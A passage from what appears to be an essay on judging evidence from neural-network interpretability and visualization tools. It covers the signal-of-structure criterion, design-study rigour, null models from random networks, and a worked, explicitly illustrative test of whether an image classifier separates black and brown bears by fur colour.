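Near zero, this penalty rises at the same rate as the usual penalty, Ax, and pushes weak activations to zero. It levels off for large x. With A and B both set to 1, its slope is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3, so it barely reduces strong activations.

The change improved the autoencoders on the two standard measures, often by a wide margin. They preserved more of the language model's performance for a given number of active features. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, some more than 10% of the time. They tried many settings but could not fix it, so they put the method aside.

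This is good evidence that inspecting features can catch a failure the metrics miss, but weaker evidence that it can confirm a success, because readable features also turn up in language models with random weights. The inspection also did not rule out the penalty permanently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) use a tanh penalty again, in an autoencoder with a different activation function and an extra penalty on inactive features. Another note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still recommends inspecting features, because the training loss is an imperfect guide to their usefulness.

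### The signal of structure

People see patterns in almost anything, which makes visual inspection unreliable. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, points out that many findings about networks rest on small sets of examples or qualitative assessments, and raises the worry of cherry-picking. Olah and Jermyn reply with a criterion they call the signal of structure. An observation meets it if it has structure that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". Such structure must belong to the thing under study, even if nobody understands it.

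Their main example is the cells that Robert Hooke saw through his microscope in the seventeenth century. A bad lens can add a blur or a flare, but not rows of small walled compartments. Cherry-picking wouldn't matter either, since the cells would be just as real if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and not reported them. Similarly, in statistical tests, a p-value of 0.028 is no longer significant after correcting for 1,000 comparisons, but a p-value of one trillionth still is.

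*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. It examines the weights between early, cruder curve detectors and later ones. Each pair of neurons has a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If both neurons prefer the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. If they prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The pattern rotates with the angle the neurons prefer.

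If the sign of each weight were decided by a coin toss, any particular pattern of 25 signs would have a chance of 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. Even if 1,000 patterns would pass for the right curve, the chance of getting one would be about 1 in 34,000 for one pair of neurons and 1 in 38 trillion for all of three pairs. Real weights are not independent coin tosses, so these figures only illustrate the argument. But it is hard to see where the rotating curves could have come from if the network had not learned them. They can't have come from a photograph, because visualizing the weights doesn't use one.

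Olah and Jermyn concede that some saliency maps fail their criterion. The maps look highly structured, but much of the structure comes from the input photograph, as the tests with randomized weights confirmed. A map may still show something about the network, but researchers need a separate argument or experiment to establish that. The clumps in the engineer's t-SNE plot also fail, because the projection software can produce them. The song titles that seemed to explain a BERT neuron fail because they depended on which collection of sentences researchers used.

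The criterion is therefore stricter than it sounds, but its weakness is that someone has to think of every other possible source of an observation, including the observer's own error. In the late nineteenth century, several astronomers drew detailed maps of canals on Mars that did not exist. Olah and Jermyn could reply that the canals were barely visible, whereas Hooke's cells were unmistakable. They also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

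### Structure and its meaning

Experts can misinterpret even unmistakable structure in a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues made the visualization of a feather neuron show a donut. The donut was real structure from inside the network, which had another neuron for donuts. An expert would have been right that the image showed structure, but wrong to conclude that this neuron detects donuts.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) shows how much work it takes to establish what a neuron responds to. Many of the images that most activate neuron 3b:379 are photographs of clocks, so someone browsing them might call it a clock detector. To check, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into groups such as "curve" and "unrelated" without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His groups matched the activations well. The researchers also drew artificial curves with no clocks in them,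 and some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles activated the neuron less, but the activation rose as the researchers rounded them into curves.

"Detects curves" also combines several claims. The researchers distinguish whether the curve itself causes the activation, whether the neuron responds to curves of many sizes and colours, and whether it has any other function. The evidence is least clear on the last question, because curves and imperfect curves account for only 55% of the neuron's total activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and they did find faint curves in many of the images labelled "unrelated". Their explanation is plausible, although an author who knew the hypothesis labelled the images.

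An expert's quote is weaker evidence than Hooke's drawings, which let readers judge the structure for themselves. If an expert says "these weights form a curve" and the paper prints the weights, the weights support the claim and the quote helps readers find the curve. A quote can therefore help show that structure exists. If she says "this neuron detects clocks", her words are evidence of what she thinks, and her interpretation of the structure remains a hypothesis.

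### What design studies aim for

Visualization researchers have their own defence of qualitative evidence, based mostly on the people who use a tool. Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner (2012), in *Design Study Methodology*, define a design study as a project in which visualization researchers analyse a real problem that domain experts face, design a tool for it, validate the design, and reflect on what they learned. They base their advice on 21 of their own projects, including at least three failures. In one of the failures, four researchers spent two years on a tool called PowerSetViewer. While they waited for real data, they developed an elegant algorithm that could handle very large datasets. When the data came, they found that they had designed it for the wrong version of the problem. Earlier work with the people who had the problem might have revealed this mistake, which speed tests could not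 have detected.

Design studies don't aim to measure average effects, which would require a fixed task and many users. A tool may have only a handful of intended users, and Sedlmair and colleagues consider it a sign of success if the experts' tasks change once they have the tool. An experiment that timed the original task could then miss the tool's main benefit.

They also aim for transferability, meaning that people with a similar problem can reuse part of the solution, and don't expect another team to arrive at the same design. Meyer and Dykes (2019), in *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study*, give an example from a project with neuroscientists who found it hard to reach a consensus. The researchers recognized the difficulty from a paper about energy analysts, borrowed its workshop method, and found that it worked.

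Meyer and Dykes propose six criteria for rigour in this kind of research:

| Criterion | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| Informed | Know earlier designs and methods well |
| Reflexive | Examine how their own hopes and presence affect the study |
| Abundant | Collect many details, voices and design ideas, over enough time |
| Plausible | Support each claim with evidence and keep its scope appropriate |
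| Resonant | Describe the work so that others can learn from it and use it |
| Transparent | Publish the evidence and reasoning, including errors and dead ends |

Many tool papers would do badly by these standards. A few short sessions are not abundant evidence, and a paper that leaves out sessions where nobody found anything is not transparent. Meyer and Dykes don't expect one study to meet all six criteria, but a team that excuses its lack of measurements by calling its work a design study can't ignore all of the criteria.

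The philosophy behind the criteria is more debatable. Meyer and Dykes hold that researchers construct this kind of knowledge, that reality is multiple, and that the same researcher might reach a different interpretation a second time. This is reasonable for a question like "what do engineers find confusing about their work?", which may have several fair answers, but not for the claim that a neuron responds to dogs. If one engineer says "dogs" and another says "grass", testing the neuron on photographs of dogs on sofas can show that one of them is wrong. Meyer and Dykes do accept that controlled studies suit many perceptual, cognitive and computational questions, and what a neuron responds to is a computational question.

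### Why controlled studies with experts are rare

*The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* (Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2019) examined 182 evaluations from 82 papers at a visual analytics conference in 2017 and 2018. Of these evaluations, 67 were case studies, 50 were inspections without participants, and only 14 measured how well users performed.

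Khayat and colleagues compare evaluation methods by validity (whether the findings are correct), generalizability (whether the findings extend to untested cases) and feasibility (whether researchers can do the study). To measure performance, researchers need a clear definition of success, realistic problems with known answers, and enough representative users. For a case study, they need only a realistic problem and an expert, because the expert judges the result. Khayat and colleagues therefore rank case studies above performance tests for feasibility and below them for the quality of the evidence.

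In principle, they define quality as the probability of avoiding every risk to validity and generalizability:

Q = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a result faced five independent risks, each with a 10% chance of invalidating it, it would have a 59% chance of being sound. But nobody knows the real probabilities, so Khayat and colleagues counted the risks and classed each as high or normal. They acknowledge that this ranking may be subjective.

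Because experts are scarce, a typical study has too few participants to reliably detect even a large improvement. For example, a tool might raise the share of engineers who can find a certain fault from half to three quarters. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 58 engineers with the tool and 58 without it, far more than the usual half-dozen participants. Testing each engineer both with and without the tool would reduce the number, but it would require a second fault of equal difficulty, because engineers who had found the first would already know the answer.

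A controlled study is sometimes more feasible than researchers suggest. Khayat and colleagues single out DeepEyes, a tool for designing neural networks, which was evaluated by inspection. Its developers could have compared it with ordinary trial and error by measuring training time and the accuracy of the finished networks. Khayat and colleagues argue that a team should justify choosing a weaker method when a stronger one is available.

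They also encourage researchers to count the insights people report, which only three of the 182 evaluations did. Researchers can do this without knowing the right answers, but then they count false insights along with true ones. The students who explored invented data would have scored well, although most of the patterns they reported were false.

### What quotes and case studies do well

Talking to experts is an excellent way to find out what they need. Sedlmair and colleagues describe a genome assembly project whose software drew pieces of sequence as nodes and their overlaps as lines. The visualization researchers noticed that the biologists often drew them the other way round on paper, so they built their tool to match, and it worked very well. In another project, experts reacted with "shock and horror" to a proposal to swap nodes and lines. Averaging the two groups' preferences would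 not have helped either design team.

Experts can't always describe their needs accurately, so Sedlmair and colleagues recommend watching them work as well as asking them. They learned little from watching in silence, because much of data analysis happens in people's heads. They got better results by watching people at their normal work and interrupting with questions.

Quotes are also useful for exposing confusion. In the income study, the scores showed that people missed the altered ages, but only a remark like P9's "makes sense" could show how someone might see evidence of a fault and accept it as a finding.

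An expert's guess can be valuable even if it is wrong, as long as someone tests it. "Maybe this neuron detects clocks" is a good hypothesis because a few drawings of curves can count against it. Experts may also notice things that nobody thought to measure, as the genomics researcher did when he saw that one layer of his network used very few of its available states.

A case study can also show that a use is possible. E3's repair of his stalled network shows that an expert can diagnose a real fault with CNNVis, even if nobody knows how often others would succeed.

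## How to test what an expert reports seeing

E3 knew his repair had worked because his network began to train. Most observations from a visualization tool don't lead to such a clear result, so someone has to design a test. A good observation to practise on is that an image classifier tells black bears from brown bears by colour.

*Summit* (2019) presents a tool for studying how InceptionV1, a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, handles a whole class of images. The tool counts how often each channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image) is among the most active, and estimates which channels influence one another most. It then draws the important channels as a graph, with a feature visualization for each.

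Summit's developers compared the graphs for the two bear classes. The classes shared many channels in the middle layers but diverged closer to the output, with separate channels for black and brown fur and for bear faces. The developers wrote that the network "appears" to classify the bears by colour, and suggested that such graphs could help test hypotheses like this one. Subramonyam and Hullman, summarising the passage, write that the analyst "verifies" the hypothesis, but they cite no further evidence.

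The graphs could also be explained by the network using the shape of the head, or the forests and rivers behind the bears. A channel can be very active without helping to identify the class. The developers found five channels that were highly active whatever the image showed, including one that responded to the image's frame, and left them out of the graphs.

Six steps would turn the observation into a supported finding, or refute it:

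| Step | For the bears | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the remark | Specify the photographs, the change and the size of the effect | Nothing yet, but it makes a test possible |
| Predict results on new inputs | Try black bears that have brown fur | The statement is true |
| Intervene | Recolour the fur | The statement is true |
| Compare with a null model | Run the photographs through random networks | The network learned the pattern |
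| Ask a second expert | Show her the graphs without the first answer | People read the display the same way |
| Measure improvement against a baseline | Compare engineers with and without Summit | The tool helps |

None of these steps shows that people like the tool, but a questionnaire can do that.

### Restating the remark so that it could prove false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that people who study neural networks rely too much on intuition. A striking picture can make viewers feel they understand a network even if it misrepresents the network. Leavitt and Morcos therefore advise researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and to state hypotheses that results could contradict.

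One example is a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When researchers removed it, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well. The neuron responded to sentiment, but the model depended on it very little. The same could be true of a channel that responds to brown fur.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages, and the bear observation can go through the same stages:

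| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's example | Bear version |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Neurons that respond to particular features are the "foundation" of how networks work | Colour is central to how the network sees bears |
| Weak | If such neurons matter, we should find some | If colour matters, we should find channels for black and brown fur |
| Average | Deleting such neurons should lower accuracy | Recolouring the fur should change the network's answer |
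| Strong | Deleting neurons for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are; if many neurons share the feature, removing their combined direction should do more damage | Recolouring the fur should change the answer much more often than recolouring the background; if the network relies on the setting, the background should matter more |

The very weak version can't fail, because "central" is undefined. Summit's developers confirmed the weak version when they found the fur channels, but a network might have such channels and hardly use them. The strong version includes a rival explanation and the result that would favour it.

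In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate this argument and add two requirements. A claim about the inside of a network should be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could disprove it. It should also be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or slightly change the inputs, and predictive, so that it specifies what will happen under new conditions. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and conclude that none meets all three requirements. These ratings are judgements based on earlier studies, since the paper includes no new experiments. The prediction requirement is still useful because a claim can pass every test on familiar data and fail on new data.

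Olah and Jermyn might object that a young field can't yet state good hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos mostly agree with them about how research starts. They call intuition an indispensable first step, and they accept that a visualization may only suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. The two pairs disagree about how much a team can publish based on looking alone.

For the bears, a testable claim might be: "In new photographs of black bears that the network classifies correctly, changing the fur from black to brown will make the network score 'brown bear' above 'black bear' at least half the time, and at least 30 percentage points more often than an equally large change to the background." The researchers should write down this claim before they see any results.

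### Testing the bears

All the results in this example are illustrative.

American black bears sometimes have brown fur. If the network relies on colour, it should misclassify these bears as brown bears more often than it does black-furred ones. Suppose it does so in 44 of 80 photographs (55%), compared with 4 of 80 (5%) for black-furred bears. This would match the prediction, but brown-furred black bears live mostly in western North America, so the difference could come from the landscape in the photographs.

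An intervention removes this problem by changing the fur and leaving the landscape alone. The researchers take 100 photographs of black-furred black bears that are new to the network and that it classifies correctly. They outline each bear and make two edited copies of each photograph. In one, they turn the fur brown but keep its shading and texture. In the other, the control, they recolour only the background, so that the total change in pixel values is the same. Both edits follow the same outline, so any artificial edge around the bear appears in both copies. They then record, for each copy, whether "brown bear" now scores higher than "black bear".

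| | Background edit switches the answer | Background edit doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur edit switches the answer | 6 | 66 | 72 |
| Fur edit doesn't | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The fur edit switched 72 answers and the background edit switched 9, a difference of 63 percentage points. Because each photograph received both edits, the standard error of the difference depends on the photographs in which only one edit worked:

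√(66 + 3 − (66 − 3)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 0.054

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 74 points, so the claim passes. It would have failed if the fur edit had changed only 12 answers. It would also have failed if the background edit had changed 65, because the network would then be sensitive to almost any recolouring.

The 28 answers that did not switch suggest that the network uses more than fur colour. The researchers should also turn brown bears black, since the effect might be weaker in that direction.

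So far, the test supports a claim about the network's answers, but not about the channels in Summit's graphs. To test the channels, an engineer could show the network a black bear, replace the activations of the brown-fur channels with values recorded from a brown bear, and see whether the answer changes to brown bear. As a control, she would do the same with an equal number of unrelated channels.

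Neither intervention shows that a network needs colour to tell the bears apart. Leavitt and Morcos make a similar point about neurons that respond mainly to one class. Deleting these neurons from a trained network can't show whether the network had to learn them, so in an earlier study the two researchers trained networks with a penalty on such neurons. The networks largely worked without them, and some performed better.

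### Comparing the network with random ones

Summit's graphs also suggest that the later layers separate the two bears. Some separation might appear even without training, because the photographs differ in colour and random layers preserve part of this difference, just as the random BERT model preserved information about words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general test for this problem. The researcher chooses a score, calculates it for the trained network, and then calculates it in the same way for N networks with the same design but random weights. If b of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

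p = (1 + b) / (N + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like one more random network, and each of the N + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest. The trained network would therefore beat all N random networks with probability 1/(N + 1), which is the smallest possible p. With 19 random networks, that is 1/20, or 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.01.

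For the bears, the score could be the accuracy of a probe that classifies the two species from one layer's activations. Suppose the probe's accuracy is 91% on the trained network and 84% to 93% on 19 random ones, three of which reach at least 91%. Then p = (1 + 3)/20 = 0.2. The engineer is right that the layer separates the bears, but she has no good evidence that training produced the separation. If she tests all nine layers that Summit shows and divides the usual limit of 0.05 by nine to allow for the multiple tests, she will need at least 179 random networks.

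This test can also confirm that a network has learned something. In one experiment, the dead-salmon researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. Probes on the word embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 0.38, but the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. In another experiment, where probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers still contained information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

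The choice of null model matters too. A random network can't name bears, so comparing its accuracy with a trained network's would show only that training works. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained network. For a claim about hue, a network trained only on grey photographs would be a closer comparison, but it would require a full training run.

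### When several explanations pass the same test

The dead-salmon paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with the bears |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample or settings, or the researchers ignore multiple comparisons | Another 100 photographs give a much smaller effect |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | The network combines colour, setting and head shape, so no single cue predicts its answers well |
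| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Hue and brightness both explain the recolouring result |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researchers measure one thing and claim another | A probe can read colour from a layer, so they conclude that the network uses colour |

Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and null models detect many mismatches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind won't solve it.

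The recolouring test has this problem because brown fur is lighter than black fur, so the edit changed brightness as well as hue. A network that responds to either could have produced the 72 switches, and 10,000 more photographs with the same edit would not show which one mattered. If the researchers instead turned the fur a grey as light as the brown, and the answer switched in 61 of the 100 photographs, most of the effect would seem to come from brightness, and "by colour" would have been a misleading way to put it.

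Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a model that translates English to Spanish. They imagine training data in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man, and a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine word "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. A sentence about a female doctor could settle the question, but no sentence in the training data can.

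Explanations of a network's internal workings can be even harder to tell apart, as a minimal example adapted from the dead-salmon paper shows. Suppose that channel A responds to brown fur and channel B to brown bears' faces, and that the network answers "brown bear" if either is active. Both are active for every brown bear and inactive for every black bear. An engineer who deletes only A will see no change in the network's answers, because B is still active, and may conclude that A is irrelevant. Another engineer who deletes only B may conclude the same about B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "only A matters" and "only B matters" are equally simple.

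Switching a channel on while the network looks at a black bear does separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Predicts the normal answers | Predicts the answer when A is switched on | Predicts the answer when B is switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only B matters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a large network, researchers often don't know which interventions would distinguish between the candidate explanations. An expert who thinks aloud will usually offer just one explanation, but the dead-salmon paper recommends that researchers in this situation report all that fit.

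### Asking a second expert

A second expert should look at the graphs and answer an open question, such as "What distinguishes these two classes?", before hearing the first expert's interpretation. If both experts mention colour, the display probably gives other people the same impression.

The experts' agreement could still come from a shared association, as in the Draw-a-Person test. Summit's developers noted that a person would probably name colour as the difference between the bears. To test this, the researchers could give a few other experts only the names of the two classes and ask what the network probably uses to tell them apart. If most of them also say colour, Summit contributed little to the agreement.

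The second expert may be more useful as a critic. Once she has given her own answer, the researchers can show her the first expert's and ask what else could explain the graphs. If she suggests brightness or the background, they can add an edit to test it.

### Measuring improvement against a baseline

Recolouring tests could also show whether Summit helps people understand networks, because people's predictions can be checked against the test results, as they are against planted faults in other studies. The researchers might run the tests on 20 pairs of similar classes, record for which pairs the network depends on colour, and ask engineers to predict the results. Half the engineers would use Summit, and the rest would see only sample photographs. If the engineers averaged 14 correct predictions with Summit and 13 with the photographs, Summit would have added little, even though its users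 were usually right.

A repair also needs a baseline. Suppose an engineer adds 500 photographs of brown-furred black bears to the training data, and the network's error rate on these bears falls from 55% to 30%. Adding 500 ordinary photographs of black bears instead lowers it only to 48%. About 18 of the 25 percentage points of improvement therefore come from choosing the right photographs. Summit may not have been necessary, though, since anyone who looked through the network's mistakes might have noticed the brown-furred bears.

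### Two tool papers that checked their insights

Subramonyam and Hullman single out two papers for testing whether insights were valid. One of them, *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), presents a tool called Perturber. Users adjust a 3D scene with sliders and watch a network's predictions change immediately. In one demonstration, giving a dog a cat's fur without changing its shape made the network classify it as a breed of cat. Changing only the shape did not have this effect.

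Five machine-learning researchers, three of whom were or became co-authors, used the tool, most of them while thinking aloud in video calls of about an hour. The interviewers asked them to say what they intended and expected before each action. Their answers included some predictions, and one of those reported in the paper was wrong. Two researchers noticed that a network trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training) seemed very sensitive to backgrounds. Three noticed that it was sensitive to changes such as zooming or rotating.

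Sietzen and colleagues then tested both observations on a network of a different design. The adversarially trained version correctly classified 12.3% of photographs with deliberately misleading backgrounds, compared with 22.3% for the standard version and 11.1% expected from guessing. This is good evidence because the experts had seen neither these networks nor these photographs. It would be stronger if we also knew both networks' accuracy on ordinary backgrounds, since adversarial training often lowers accuracy in general.

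The evidence on rotation is more limited. The researchers rendered 28 views of each of the tool's four 3D models and measured how much the networks' scores fluctuated as the object turned. The adversarially trained network's scores fluctuated considerably more for three of the four models. The test used a new network but the same artificial objects, so it doesn't show that the result holds for photographs.

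These tests support what the experts said about networks, but not the claim that Perturber helped the experts, because nobody looked for the weaknesses without it.

The other paper, *TopoAct* (2019), presents a tool that groups similar activations into clusters and draws lines between overlapping clusters. In one layer of InceptionV1, the drawing split into a branch of animal legs and a branch of human faces. To check the split, the researchers used PCA to project the activations in both branches together with about 86,000 neighbouring ones. The branches formed clusters separable from their neighbours, which the researchers say "confirms" that the split is "not spurious".

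The projection is a reasonable check on whether the drawing software produced the split between "legs" and "faces". But the researchers reused the same activations, and they had chosen the points because the drawing already separated them. The projection also can't show whether "legs" and "faces" are the right descriptions, or whether the network uses the distinction. Using new photographs and a random network would have made a better test. *TopoAct* acknowledges that the stability of its results needs further analysis, and that users might adjust the settings until they see what they want to see.

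### What to report, and what the checks cost

Subramonyam and Hullman propose that papers on these tools report seven things:

- every dataset used in the examples and evaluations
- limits on the size of data or model that the tool can handle, including memory
- how long people need to learn the tool, and how long the experts in the study took
- where users got confused or failed
- summary statistics for the model before and after any change that the tool inspired
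- the settings used to process the data, and how the researchers arrived at them
- how much time and effort the researchers spent finding the insights they present

They call these suggestions tentative. A paper could report all seven and still present an untested insight as true. The dead-salmon paper partly addresses this problem by recommending that researchers report their null models and the alternative explanations they have not ruled out.

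Restating a remark takes minutes, and consulting a second expert takes perhaps an hour, if the team can find one. The recolouring test would take longer because outlining 100 bears by hand, at five minutes per photograph, would take a little over eight hours. The network could then classify all the edited copies in seconds. Random networks take little compute because they need no training, and according to the dead-salmon paper, several other null models require at most one run of the data through the network.

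Comparing engineers with and without the tool is by far the most demanding check, since it may require more than a hundred engineers. A team needs it to claim that its tool improves people's work, but not to claim only that it learned something about a network.

The time an intervention takes is a weaker excuse for skipping it. The experts who advised on Perturber said that it takes several hours to set up an experiment that alters images and compares networks' answers, which is little compared with the year it took to design CNNVis.
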